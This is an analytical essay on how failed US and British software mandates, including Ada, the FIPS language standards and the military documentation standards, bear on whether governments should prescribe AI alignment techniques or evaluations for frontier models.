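# What failed government mandates of software methods predict for prescribing AI development practices

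## What governments required of software makers, and what they could require of AI developers

A software mandate is a binding government requirement to use a named programming language, development process or test. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the United States and Britain imposed several, mostly on the agencies and contractors that wrote software for government use, and later withdrew most of them. Governments now deciding how to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models could similarly require them by law to train their models with a particular safety method or put them through a particular test. People who have studied the software mandates disagree about what lessons to draw from this precedent.

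Mandates usually allowed waivers, which are official permission not to follow a mandate in a particular case. From 1987, for example, the US Department of Defense required the programming language Ada for most of its software, but a project could get a waiver to use another approved language by showing that it would cost less over the software's whole life. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), an expert committee's review of that policy, is one of the best accounts of why a government would want such a rule.

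### Why governments prescribed

The department's trouble began with the number of programming languages it used. Each military service had developed its own, and many contractors wrote in a language unique to one project. Nobody made a thorough count, but the National Research Council repeats a common estimate of at least 450 general-purpose languages and dialects. Each needed its own compiler (the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions), tools and trained programmers. Often only the firm that had built a system could maintain it, so the department had to keep paying that firm. Between 1968 and 1973 the total cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51 percent, although hardware was becoming much cheaper. Most officials at the time saw the rise as a symptom of a software crisis, though some people argued that the extra money bought more capable systems.

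Civilian agencies had a related problem with COBOL, a language for business programs. Its compilers behaved differently from one manufacturer to the next, so an agency that changed computers might have to rework its programs. In the Brooks Act of 1965, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, to develop uniform computing standards for federal agencies. NIST published them as Federal Information Processing Standards, or FIPS. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, the legal scholar Choi argues that the programme's main motive was portability, because a program that could move between machines would be cheaper to develop and maintain. By 1983 NIST estimated that maintenance took 60 to 70 percent of all resources used for application software.

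Standards were also meant to reduce dependence on single suppliers, and that aim outlasted some of the mandates. When the government stopped requiring agencies to buy one family of networking products, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* (1995) still described "increasing alternative sources of supply" as a way to cut costs.

Some officials hoped for better software as well as cheaper software. NIST expected good languages to help programmers make fewer errors, and some of Ada's backers saw the switch to a new language as a chance to improve engineering practice across the whole department. According to the National Research Council, the department knew it had software problems deeper than its choice of languages, but the language problem looked like one that a technical solution could fix.

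### A short chronology

- 1972: NIST adopts COBOL as the first federal standard programming language.
- 1983: The Department of Defense requires Ada, a language designed to its own specification, for all new mission-critical software.
- 1983: The department publishes the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading the security of computer systems. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes the 1987 policy that made one of its lower grades compulsory for systems handling national security information.
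- 1985: The department issues DOD-STD-2167, a standard for developing and documenting military software. The standards library SE Goldmine dates a revision to 1988 and a replacement to December 1994.
- 1987: The department extends the Ada requirement to most of the software that it buys or writes.
- 1989: The US government adopts GOSIP, a required set of networking protocols. The Department of Energy's *GOSIP overview* puts the start of enforcement in August 1990, and NIST removed the requirement in May 1995.
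- 1991: Britain's Ministry of Defence issues an interim standard, Def Stan 00-55, for safety-critical software. As Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, observes, it made formal methods compulsory, meaning that developers had to specify and check programs with mathematics, including proof.

The withdrawal of a requirement is weak evidence that the method was bad. The British ministry declared its standard obsolete in 2005, yet Jolliffe (2014) reports in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that it remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards and that the ministry decided to bring it back. Ada was still the most common language in mission-critical defence software when the National Research Council reviewed the mandate. A few requirements, chiefly federal encryption standards, have never been dropped.

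The 1985 entry needs explanation because many people remember the military documentation standards as the rules that forced the waterfall process on contractors. In a waterfall process, a team writes down everything the software must do, then designs, codes and tests it, finishing and documenting each stage before starting the next. This approach suits a bridge, whose purpose rarely changes during construction, better than it suits software whose users discover what they need only after trying an early version. By then the requirements document is closed and the budget is committed.

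The Department of Defense's standard DOD-STD-2167 did not clearly require a waterfall process, a single pass through the stages of development, despite its reputation for doing so. The introduction to the original version, *Defense System Software Development* (1985), describes software development as usually iterative. But the standard also came with formal reviews and audits that suited a single pass, and contractors commonly took the 1988 revision to require one. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the department, had urged it to remove waterfall assumptions from its software standards. The paperwork that a rule demands can therefore prescribe a method in practice, even where the rule's text allows others.

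### Four kinds of rule

Requiring a named method is only one way a government can regulate a product. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether the government intervenes while a firm is planning, while it is acting, or when its output reaches the public.

A prescriptive rule applies while the firm is acting and specifies the technique it must use. The Ada mandate is a clear example in software. For AI, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule requiring a chatbot to respond in a set way when a user asks for self-harm instructions, such as by giving details of a crisis hotline. Compliance with such a rule is easy to check, but the regulator has to know the right response in advance.

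A performance-based rule sets a measurable result and leaves the technique open. The federal COBOL standard worked roughly this way for the firms that made compilers. NIST ran a validation service that checked whether each compiler implemented the language correctly, which engineers call a conformance test, and makers could choose how their compilers did the translating. For programmers ordered to write in COBOL, the same standard was prescriptive. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a car's braking system that relies on AI, which a regulator could reasonably expect to pass the same stopping test as any other brakes. They think such tests are much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because people use it for so many purposes.

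Some writers on AI extend the term "performance-based" to broad principles. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) counts a required result as performance-based whether the rule states it as a metric or only as a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle, but an inspector would have nothing to measure under such a rule. The narrower sense of the term, which requires a measurable result, is more useful for deciding what a regulator can check.

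Management-based rules apply at the planning stage, requiring a firm to analyse its own risks, plan how to control them and document what it does. Coglianese and Lazer developed the idea partly from food safety, where US regulators since the 1990s have made meat processors identify each point at which contamination could occur, set their own limits there and keep records. The software counterpart is Def Stan 00-56, which Britain's Ministry of Defence issued in 1991 alongside its standard on formal methods. According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, it governed the analysis of hazards and the safety classification of computer systems in defence equipment. In AI, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, including looking for new risks after the product is on sale.

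A disclosure rule requires a firm to publish or report what it does. The Orange Book contained a modest one. A vendor that wanted a product graded at class C2, the level that became compulsory for national security systems, had to give the government's evaluators a user's guide, an administrator's manual, records of its security tests and a short account of the design. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a duty on every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content. Coglianese and Lazer would not always treat disclosure as a separate kind of rule. They regard disclosure meant to inform the public as a goal that a government can pursue through other kinds of rule, and disclosure meant to make managers pay attention to their own risks as an elementary form of management-based regulation.

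Real laws combine these kinds of requirement. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires each large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill digest reproduced by CalMatters. The duty to write and implement the framework is management-based, and the duty to publish it is a disclosure requirement. Neither requires a particular safety technique.

### Frontier models, alignment techniques and evaluations

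A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing computer code, answering medical questions and summarising contracts. The frontier moves as newer models appear, so lawmakers have to define which models they mean. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as applying to the developers of the largest foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt to particular tasks. The EU instead singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the most powerful capabilities and can spread widely.

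An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI model act as its developers and users intend. Training on human preferences is among the best known. Developers start with a model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It writes fluently, but it will continue a request for help in any way that text makes likely, whether or not the result is useful. The developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They use those choices to train a second model that scores answers, so that a wider gap between two scores means a higher chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that score well. The method depends on the raters' judgement, and an answer that people approve of in a quick comparison can still be wrong.

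A government could write that procedure into a rule, as the Department of Defense wrote Ada into its contracts. The one-line description leaves out who the raters are, what instructions they follow, and how strongly the scores should change the model, so the rule would have to specify these. For a programming language, a published specification settles the comparable questions.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software, or what it tends to do, such as whether it will deceive a user to finish a task. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", and to include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article requires a type of test but does not specify its content. Conformance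 tests for compilers were easier to write because a written definition of the language gave the right answer in each case. No comparable document defines correct behaviour for a model that will answer almost any question.

### Four readings of the record

Choi and others conclude from the federal software standards that governments should not prescribe software methods, because practice varies too much and changes too quickly for an official choice to stay a good one. Another reading, based on the history of Ada, is that the mandates failed because they were badly administered, and that a government can prescribe a sound method if its officials understand the technology, handle waivers sensibly and keep paying for upkeep. A regulator could instead require evidence that a system is safe and leave the technique open. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) describes standards that do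 not restrict how developers work but require a rigorous argument for confidence in the result. The last reading, which uses encryption as its model, is that governments should prescribe a technique only where the task is narrow and a test can show whether a product complies.

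## The case against prescribing techniques: the record of US federal software standards

Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, gives three reasons why the federal software standards failed. NIST took too long to write them, and it tried to standardise activities so broad that nobody could measure compliance. Most important, in Choi's view, it could find no expert agreement on good practice for those activities. He describes NIST's work as careful, so he expects that another agency would meet the same obstacles.

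### Slow standards for programming languages

In 1977 NIST estimated that a new standard took three years on average if its own staff wrote it, and five if they worked with an outside body. This was usually the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation through which companies, government agencies and other users agree on technical standards. In the first decade after the Brooks Act, NIST published only 27 FIPS, most of them on simple matters such as punched cards, magnetic tape and codes for states and counties. It published 97 more between 1976 and 1986, but Choi points out that their topics closely followed priorities it had set in 1969.

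The programming languages took the slower route. ANSI did most of the work of specifying each language, usually over several years, and NIST then took about two more years to adopt the result. NIST adopted ANSI's 1968 COBOL standard without changes four years after it was issued. The adoption dates below come from Choi, and the withdrawal dates come from NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016).

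| Language | Federal standard adopted | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 1972 | 2000 |
| BASIC | 1980 | 1997 |
| FORTRAN | 1980 | 1998 |
| Pascal | 1985 | 1997 |
| Ada | 1985 | 2000 |
| MUMPS (developed for hospital computing) | 1986 | 1998 |
| SQL (for querying databases) | 1987 | 2005 |
| C | 1991 | 2000 |

FORTRAN dates from the late 1950s and BASIC from 1963, so both languages were about twenty years old when they became federal standards. The delay in standardizing C did more damage. NIST had invested heavily in COBOL because it expected the language to dominate for many years, but software vendors and their customers moved to newer languages such as C. In 1981, NIST predicted that federal use of COBOL would grow and that use of newer languages such as BASIC would shrink, reasoning that vendors would struggle to teach people new technology. Choi notes that the prediction was wrong.

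Revisions were slow too. When NIST withdrew the FORTRAN standard in 1998, the index still listed it as adopting the 1978 version of the language. The COBOL and Ada standards were more current, since NIST had updated both in 1995.

Part of the delay came from a shortage of money. By 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, had reported a dozen times that NIST lacked the funds and staff to meet its responsibilities. A better-funded agency might have written standards faster, although it would still have had to wait for ANSI. This weakens Choi's claim that any agency would have struggled as NIST did, at least on speed.

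The same timetable would be a serious problem for a rule about AI. A standard that took five years and was begun at the end of 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would be approved at the end of 2026. Handing the work to a private standards body might not help, because NIST estimated that outside bodies added two years.

### How the language rules loosened

In 1980 NIST limited agencies to the approved languages, then COBOL, BASIC and FORTRAN. It hoped the government's purchasing power would lead the rest of the industry to use the same languages. But companies such as Microsoft and Apple chose more capable languages that were not on the list, and NIST had dropped the restriction by the mid-1980s.

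NIST also retreated on language extensions. Compiler makers often added features that were not in the language standard, which undermined the portability NIST wanted. In the COBOL standard of the mid-1970s, NIST told agencies to use extensions only when the gains clearly outweighed the difficulties. Programmers resisted, and by 1985 NIST conceded in its Pascal standard that such features "can be very useful", though it warned that they made programs harder to move. The federal Ada standard was an exception and allowed no extensions.

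The rules on waivers first became stricter and then much looser:

- In the mid-1970s, only the head of an agency could waive the COBOL standard, and had to do so before the agency built or bought anything.
- In 1980, an agency that wanted to depart from the BASIC or FORTRAN standard had to apply in writing and wait for approval from the Secretary of Commerce.
- In 1987, the SQL standard let agency heads approve waivers themselves.
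- In 1991, the C standard let agency heads act without any written request if they decided that their agency could not meet the standard's conditions.

Choi reads the last change as an admission that informal, unwritten waivers had become necessary. He argues that the standards had become an obstacle and that agencies often ignored them. The evidence for this is mostly qualitative. For example, a 1984 NIST guide described extensive government use of programs written in unapproved languages such as C, or in versions of BASIC that did not comply with the standard.

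He also argues that the rigid standards pushed the government away from writing its own software. In 1985 a NIST publication reported that the government still custom-built more than 90 percent of its software. By 1994 the Defense Science Board was recommending commercial practices because they delivered more capable systems sooner and at lower cost. Ready-made commercial software offered far more features for the money than programs written to federal rules. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because ready-made software was getting cheaper and better for every buyer in those years, and neither the 1985 figure nor the 1994 report separates that trend from the effect of the standards.

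COBOL counts against a general claim that language mandates fail. By 1977 more than 61 percent of domestic federal computer installations used it, and Choi calls the compiler validation service an early success. NIST had taken part in COBOL's development since 1959, ANSI had already agreed on a specification, and businesses were using the language, so the mandate settled differences between versions of a tool that people had already chosen. NIST had much less success when it tried to stop people from choosing a different tool.

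### Standards for how to develop software

NIST's attempts to standardise the whole process of software development were more ambitious. In the early 1970s it began planning a handbook of software engineering, and over the next decade it published standards and guidance on documentation, design, tools, testing and maintenance. According to Choi, the earlier FIPS had described technology and practices already in use, while the new publications increasingly described how NIST thought people ought to work.

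FIPS 38, published in 1976, gave detailed instructions for documenting a program at each stage of its development. NIST regarded the documents as the primary work and the code as secondary, but few programmers worked that way. Six years later, NIST held a workshop on FIPS 38 and admitted that many software users did not know the guidelines existed. One participant blamed programmers for not taking documentation seriously. More participants thought that projects differed too much for documentation to be standardized, and that following FIPS 38 did not produce useful results. FIPS 38 also allowed writers to depart from its instructions completely, which one critic at the workshop thought defeated its purpose.

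FIPS 101 followed in 1983 and recommended that developers write a plan for validation, verification and testing at the start of a project. Validation means checking that the finished program meets its requirements, and verification means checking that the work is consistent from one stage to the next. NIST wanted the plan finished before anyone wrote code, as in a waterfall process.

FIPS 101 told developers to consider the project's needs, size, complexity, schedule and budget when deciding what the plan should contain, and said that no single technique could guarantee a correct program. A companion guide left open how to choose techniques and tools for a particular project. Suppose that one team tests every component of a payroll system and another tries a few sample payslips at the end. If both write a plan explaining why their approach fits their budget and schedule, an inspector can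 easily check only that the plans exist, and has little basis for telling the good one from the bad one.

Later publications required even less. FIPS 132, which NIST issued in 1987, specified no minimum set of checks for noncritical software. In a guide two years later, NIST acknowledged that developers in a competitive market often ignored the approach it recommended. Choi concludes that compliance had come to mean producing extra paperwork to justify decisions that developers made case by case.

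None of these publications was strictly a mandate. FIPS 38, 101 and 132 all had the word "guideline" in their titles. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of Thirty-One Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (1998), which covered FIPS 101 and 132, explained that some of the 31 standards were advisory and not binding. Their history shows that a capable agency, after more than a decade of work, could not write a general process standard definite enough for an inspector to enforce, but it does not show what happens when a government compels people to follow a development process. A regulator that wanted to require "adequate testing" of every AI model would face the same drafting problem before any question of compliance arose.

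### What NIST withdrew, and why

Between 1992 and 1996 NIST withdrew 47 standards in four batches. Most covered storage media and equipment such as floppy disks, magnetic tape and punched cards, but in August 1995 it also withdrew FIPS 38 and eight other guidelines and guides. From 1997 to 2015 NIST withdrew another 115 in six batches.

| Date | Number | Languages and software methods included | Main reasons NIST gave |
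|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | 33 | BASIC, Pascal, a guide to comparing development tools | Obsolete, or behind current industry standards |
| November 1998 | 16 | FORTRAN, MUMPS | Obsolete, or behind current industry standards |
| February 2000 | 33 | COBOL, Ada, C, guidelines on testing and maintenance | The same, and in some cases commercial products already followed the industry standard |
| February 2005 | 17 | SQL | Behind industry standards, other agencies' data codes or current security practice |
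| September 2008 | 10 | Two methods for diagramming business processes and data | Behind industry standards, or based on obsolete federal specifications |
| October 2015 | 6 | None | Not updated to refer to current standards |
| **Total** | **115** | | |

The total of 115 greatly overstates the number of failed software mandates. Only twelve were either standards for languages on Choi's list or guidelines on developing software. Many of the others dealt with subjects such as fax machines and building wiring, and nine of the 33 that NIST dropped in 2000 were about modems. Judging by their titles, 28 of the 115 were guides or guidelines, including all four on software development, so only eight of the twelve were binding standards, all for programming languages.

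The most common reason for withdrawal was that a private standard covered the same subject. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 told federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which are technical standards agreed in private standards bodies. An agency could still write its own if no suitable private standard existed or using one was impractical. Most of the FIPS on languages and equipment adopted an ANSI or international standard, so NIST (1997) concluded that federal duplicates were no longer needed.

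A second reason was that the federal copies had gone out of date. When an industry body revised a standard, the FIPS that referred to the old version stayed in force until NIST revised it too. NIST conceded in *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Thirty-Three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (2000), which covered the next large batch, that the result was "obsolete, but mandatory, standards for agency use". This directly supports the first part of Choi's argument, since a binding rule had held agencies to older technology after the industry body had updated its standard.

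Industry had never adopted some of the standards. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of Thirty-two Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (1996), which preceded the 1997 batch, mentioned specifications that no commercial off-the-shelf product had implemented. It also listed advisory guidelines from the era of centralised mainframes, some nearly twenty years old, that NIST did not think were worth the cost of revising.

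New technology made other standards unnecessary. In 1994 NIST adopted a standard method for cataloguing government information so that the public could find it. According to NIST's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Ten Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2008), the Department of Energy supported withdrawing the standard because search engines such as Google let people find the information without laborious cataloguing.

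The last group was codes that other agencies maintained, such as those for counties and federal organisations. Withdrawing these standards sometimes upset people who still relied on them. One commenter in NIST's *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Seventeen (17) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2005) called the codes for federal organisations vital for sharing information and pointed out that they had no commercial equivalent. NIST replied that the Bureau of the Census would continue to maintain the codes, and withdrew the standard.

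### The objection that private standards took over

In October 1996, while the withdrawals were happening, Richard Hogan, an official at the US Geological Survey, made the main objection to reading them as failures. His messages are on the website of the software project py-iso8211, under the title *Withdrawal of FIPS / Usage of ISO standards*. Hogan explained that federal standards had taken precedence over private ones until new legislation reversed the order. NIST was therefore removing the federal label from standards that continued under national or international names. SGML, a system for marking up the structure of documents, was still an international standard after it stopped being FIPS 152. On this view, users would notice little beyond the change of number.

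NIST's handling of the exceptions fits Hogan's account. In 1998 the agency proposed withdrawing 19 standards and received comments in favour of keeping some. According to NIST's *Approval of Withdrawal of Sixteen Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (1998), it kept two diagramming methods, IDEF0 and IDEF1X, until voluntary industry standards were available. It also kept the standard for C until its C compiler testing programme ended. Neither decision suggests officials thought the methods were bad.

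The testing programme itself ended because NIST's priorities changed. NIST announced in its *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) that a new laboratory would concentrate on developing tests for emerging technologies and stop running testing services for established ones. It ended the tests for SQL, proposed to end those for COBOL, FORTRAN and C, and gave away its test software so that others could run the tests. NIST gave up compiler validation, which Choi counts among its successes, without finding that the service had failed.

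Two separate requirements ended at different times, and Hogan's objection applies to only one of them. The first limited which languages agencies could use. NIST abandoned it by the mid-1980s because industry and many agencies had moved to other languages, and no private body took it over. The second required a compiler for a chosen language, such as COBOL, to conform to a federal specification. It lasted until the withdrawals of 1997 to 2005, after which private standards mostly replaced it. So the rule that prescribed a choice of technique did fail, about a decade before the 1995 law.

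Choi also answers the second point. He regards the 1995 law as the end of a long retreat from government-written standards, which had become hard to justify because commercial software kept outperforming software that the government had specified. As evidence, he cites a member of Congress who, during the debate on the law, praised the Secretary of Defense for reducing waste by replacing most military specifications with private standards. But that reform concerned military specifications in general, so the praise is better evidence that Congress had tired of government specifications than that software standards in particular had cost too much.

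### The standards still in force

Only three of the FIPS numbered 1 to 196 remain in force. Including later ones, Choi counted nine in force in November 2024: six for cryptography, one for verifying people's identity, and two for information security more broadly. His count omits three that NIST approved on 13 August 2024, which bring the total to twelve. All three are for encryption or digital signatures designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Choi's statement that NIST had issued no new FIPS since 2015 was therefore out of date.

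The three additions strengthen his argument, because he holds that federal standards work best on narrow tasks and treats encryption as an exception that supports this rule. An encryption algorithm performs one mathematical function, so experts can compare candidates by strength and speed and test whether a product implements the chosen one correctly. All twelve surviving standards concern security, and none prescribes a programming language or a way to run a software project.

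### What this implies for AI

When presidents later asked NIST to improve the security of software and the trustworthiness of AI, it wrote voluntary frameworks instead of returning to binding standards. The first, for cybersecurity, came out in 2014. In the *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, NIST asks organisations to set up oversight of AI risks, and to identify, measure and then manage them. It leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable thresholds to human judgement. Choi complains that an organisation can adopt such a framework without changing anything it does.

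The cybersecurity framework shows how this happens. One of its items advises organisations to fix newly identified vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. Under the more detailed controls that the item refers to, each organisation chooses which metrics to monitor and how often, and sets its own deadline for repairing flaws. Two companies could both report that they follow the framework while one repairs serious flaws in a day and the other in a year.

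Choi rejects more flattering explanations for this approach. He argues that NIST is probably not holding back to let a young technology develop, because it has studied software standards for more than fifty years. Nor does he think the preference for private standards prevents it from acting, because the law allows an agency to write its own where no good private standard exists. He thinks it more likely that NIST knows it cannot do what presidents have asked and does not want to repeat its earlier experience. He calls its retreat "the strongest possible indictment against centralized, uniform mandates". That is a lot to infer from NIST's silence about its motives. NIST also has no power to enforce its own rules, so it might prefer voluntary guidance whatever it believed about the science.

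Choi addresses his practical conclusion mainly to lawmakers who want to use NIST's frameworks to decide legal liability. Ohio did this in 2018, when it gave businesses that followed a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, a defence against data breach lawsuits. Choi argues that a framework with no minimum requirements cannot separate careful firms from careless ones, and that any legal standard for software will have to allow many different ways of working. The same reasoning counts against a law requiring every developer of frontier models to use one particular alignment technique.

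The record also counts against some of the alternatives to prescription. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 was a management-based rule that required federal agencies to manage their security risks under a process NIST designed. Critics whom Choi cites called it a "paperwork drill", and one reported that security incidents rose by more than 1,120 percent between fiscal years 2006 and 2014. The rise is poor evidence on its own, because attackers became more active in those years and agencies may have become better at detecting incidents. The paperwork complaint is harder to dismiss because it matches what happened with FIPS 38 and FIPS 101.

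Yet Choi concedes at the end that AI may be easier to standardise than ordinary software. He reasons that AI's core methods are highly mathematical, like those of cryptography, so objective measurement may be possible. NIST could certify standard datasets for training and testing models, much as it once validated compilers. He also sees relatively few qualified practitioners and a fairly narrow range of techniques with practical effect, which could make it easier for the field to agree on a code of conduct.

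The comparison with cryptography is the least convincing of these. A cipher has a single purpose, which its mathematics describes completely, but the mathematics of training on human preferences does not specify whose judgements the model learns from. A regulator could therefore check that a developer had run the procedure correctly and still know little about whether the model was safe.

The small number of leading developers is a better reason for optimism. Federal agencies in the 1980s were trying to standardise the work of a large and varied population of programmers, while a rule for frontier models would apply to a handful of companies. If those companies already used much the same technique, a regulator could make it a standard, as NIST did with COBOL. The rule would bind any company that lagged behind and stop the others from abandoning the technique under commercial pressure. But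 it would hinder the companies as soon as they found something better, unless the regulator could revise it much faster than NIST revised its FORTRAN standard.

Choi advises NIST to start by compiling and publishing information about how the leading AI companies build their models, and to avoid idealised practices that do not match commercial reality. NIST would need the companies' cooperation or a law requiring them to report. A government persuaded by his argument would therefore make disclosure its first binding rule, and would not decide whether to prescribe a technique until the disclosures showed that developers had converged on one.

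## The case that the mandate was badly run: the Ada programming language

Choi thinks any agency would have failed where NIST did, because software work varies too much to prescribe. The history of Ada supports another explanation, that a government can pick a good method but manage the requirement so badly that people stop obeying it. The best source for this view is the National Research Council committee that reviewed the mandate. The committee judged Ada the strongest language for weapons software, criticized most of the Department of Defense's handling of the policy, and advised the department to keep a narrower version. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense who had asked for the review, ended the requirement altogether in April 1997.

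### From 450 languages to one

In 1976 the department told its projects to choose a language from an approved list unless another would cost less. No existing language suited embedded software, which runs inside equipment such as missiles and radars and accounted for more than half of the department's estimated software costs. The department therefore decided to create a new language. Its staff, its contractors and many of the world's specialists in programming languages drew up the requirements and judged the prototypes. The department released Ada in 1980, and it became a standard in 1983.

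Auditors expected a large return. GAO (1983), the General Accounting Office, estimated that adopting a single standard language could save $1.5 billion a year.

The estimate of 450 languages and dialects had little evidence behind it. *A Survey of Computer Programming Languages Currently Used in the Department of Defense* (Hook, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1995) traced it to David Fisher, the technical adviser to the group that launched Ada, who had admitted in the 1970s that nobody knew whether the true number was 500 or 1,500. When the survey team contacted Fisher, he could not recall anyone making a systematic count. The team found 37 languages in the major systems it surveyed in 1994, but that figure is not directly comparable with 450 because the survey did not count dialects separately and covered only larger programmes.

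The Department of Defense issued the first mandate in June 1983. Its *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1983) required Ada for mission-critical programmes that entered advanced development from January 1984 or full-scale engineering from July 1984. Contractors could use only compilers validated by the Ada Joint Program Office, which managed the language. Many contracts still went to projects in other languages, partly because the tools for Ada were immature.

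The department responded by widening the rule. The Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987) made Ada the default for nearly all its software and listed nine approved alternatives, which did not include C. Waiver applications had to analyze risks and the software's lifetime costs. Projects did not need a waiver for ready-made commercial software that the department would not modify or maintain. By 1991 Congress had also put the requirement into law. The statute, which Wheeler quotes on a personal website, applied to all of the department's software "where cost effective" and allowed a designated official to grant exemptions.

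### How Ada catches errors

Ada's designers wanted the compiler to find as many mistakes as possible before a program ran, and the running program to detect most of the rest. Suppose a programmer stores one altitude in feet and another in metres. In Ada, the programmer can declare feet and metres as separate types of number, and the compiler will reject code that adds one to the other. In C, both would normally be plain numbers, and the program would add them without reporting an error.

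Other checks happen while the program runs. If a program tries to access the eleventh item in a ten-item list, Ada stops the operation and signals an error, and the programmer can write code to recover from it. A C program may read or overwrite whatever is next to the list in memory. Ada also checks pointers, which are variables that hold the memory address of other data. A pointer starts out empty by default, and the program signals an error if it tries to follow an empty one.

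Ada also helps large teams combine their work. Each module has a specification, which states what it offers other modules, and a separate body, which implements it. Teams can check the specifications against one another before anyone writes the bodies, so a mismatch between, say, a radar module and a display module appears early, when it is easy to fix. For equipment that must respond within a fixed time, Ada has built-in ways to run several tasks at once and to reduce the risk that an urgent task will wait indefinitely for a less urgent one.

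All this checking made Ada compilers larger and more expensive to build than C compilers, which became a serious problem for the mandate.

### Was Ada better?

Bad management can explain the failure only if Ada was worth requiring. The National Research Council committee had two sets of expert ratings. In 1985 a study for the Federal Aviation Administration scored languages on 48 features, with a maximum of 100 points, and gave Ada 76.6, C 59.5 and FORTRAN 47.0. In 1991 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same scales and gave Ada 78.8 and C++ 64.0. Ada did best on reliability and worst on efficiency. These scores are expert opinions of the language's design, and government agencies had carried out or directed most evaluations of this kind.

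Data from real projects are more useful, and *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (Zeigler 1995) has some of the best. Verdix, a company that sold tools to Ada programmers, had recorded every change to its main product since 1983. It started the product in C because no good Ada compiler was available, began using Ada in 1986, and had about equal amounts of each by 1991. Nearly all of its 60 or so developers wrote in both languages, with the same design methods, debugger and tests. This largely avoided a problem with most language comparisons, which compare the work of different teams.

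By October 1994 the product contained about 1.5 million lines of C and 1.3 million lines of Ada. A line of C had cost $10.52 to develop and a line of Ada $6.62. Customers had found 0.676 defects per thousand lines in the C code and 0.096 in the Ada code, a sevenfold difference. Because one language may need more lines than another for the same job, Zeigler also compared the cost of adding a feature, which was 1.63 times as high in C. The committee instead adjusted the cost per line, lowering the ratio of C to Ada from 1.59 to 1.37 because it calculated that Ada needed 16 percent more lines per feature. That adjustment looks mistaken, because Zeigler's totals work out at about 57 lines per feature in C and 55 in Ada.

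The study has weaknesses that favour Ada. C made up the oldest and largest parts of the product, where bugs are most likely. Ada's relative advantage was also smaller on difficult work. In the ten most expensive directories for each language, C code needed 0.62 fixes per feature and Ada code 0.39. When Verdix rewrote the optimiser component in Ada, customers reported 10 bugs in four years of service, compared with 31 for the C version. But different people wrote the new optimiser, with a new design. Zeigler also worked for Rational, the Ada vendor that had merged with Verdix. A critic in the newsgroup thread *Re: Justifying Development tools* complained that Zeigler had tried to correct for several variables one at a time afterwards, which is a poor substitute for a designed experiment.

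The committee compared Zeigler's figures with three other sets of data. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had tracked programs for satellite flight dynamics. The consultant Donald Reifer, a former director of the Ada Joint Program Office, had a private database of 190 projects. Capers Jones, another consultant, had compared the cost of a telephone switching system in several languages. Jones measured cost and defects per function point, a measure of how much a program does.

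| Data | Type of software | Cost | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeigler | Compilers and tools | Ada $6.62 a line, C $10.52 | Ada 0.10 per thousand lines, C 0.68 |
| NASA | Satellite flight dynamics | Ada 40 percent below FORTRAN for the same functions | Ada 2.1 per thousand lines, FORTRAN 4.8 |
| Reifer | Airborne and space weapons | Ada $150 a line, C $175 | Ada 0.3 per thousand lines, C 0.8, C++ 0.6 |
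| Reifer | Military information systems | Ada $30 a line, C and C++ $25 | Ada 3.0 per thousand lines, C 6.0, C++ 4.0 |
| Jones | Telecommunications | Ada $1,760 per function point, C $2,966, C++ $1,180 | Ada 0.17 per function point, C 0.29, C++ 0.14 |

Ada code has fewer defects than C or FORTRAN code in every row. The results on cost are mixed, and in Jones's data C++ does slightly better than Ada on both defects and cost. NASA's experience suggests that some of Ada's early advantage came from the way people used it. NASA's Ada teams first saved money by reusing more code, and its FORTRAN teams made comparable gains when they adopted the same approach.

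Boeing, however, found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it, according to a Boeing manager whom the National Research Council cites. The company had chosen Ada as its preferred language for airborne software in 1985, and suppliers used it for 60 percent of the systems on the 777 airliner. The other main language in new development was C.

The committee concluded that the evidence justified a claim of fewer defects but was too weak to establish lower costs. It described most of the data as unscientific and said that "no strong conclusions are warranted". It added that the shortage of contrary data might only mean that nobody was campaigning for another language in weapons systems. But in its formal recommendations, the committee stated that Ada gave the department better warfighting software at a lower cost over the software's life. Two of the committee's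 members represented firms that sold Ada products.

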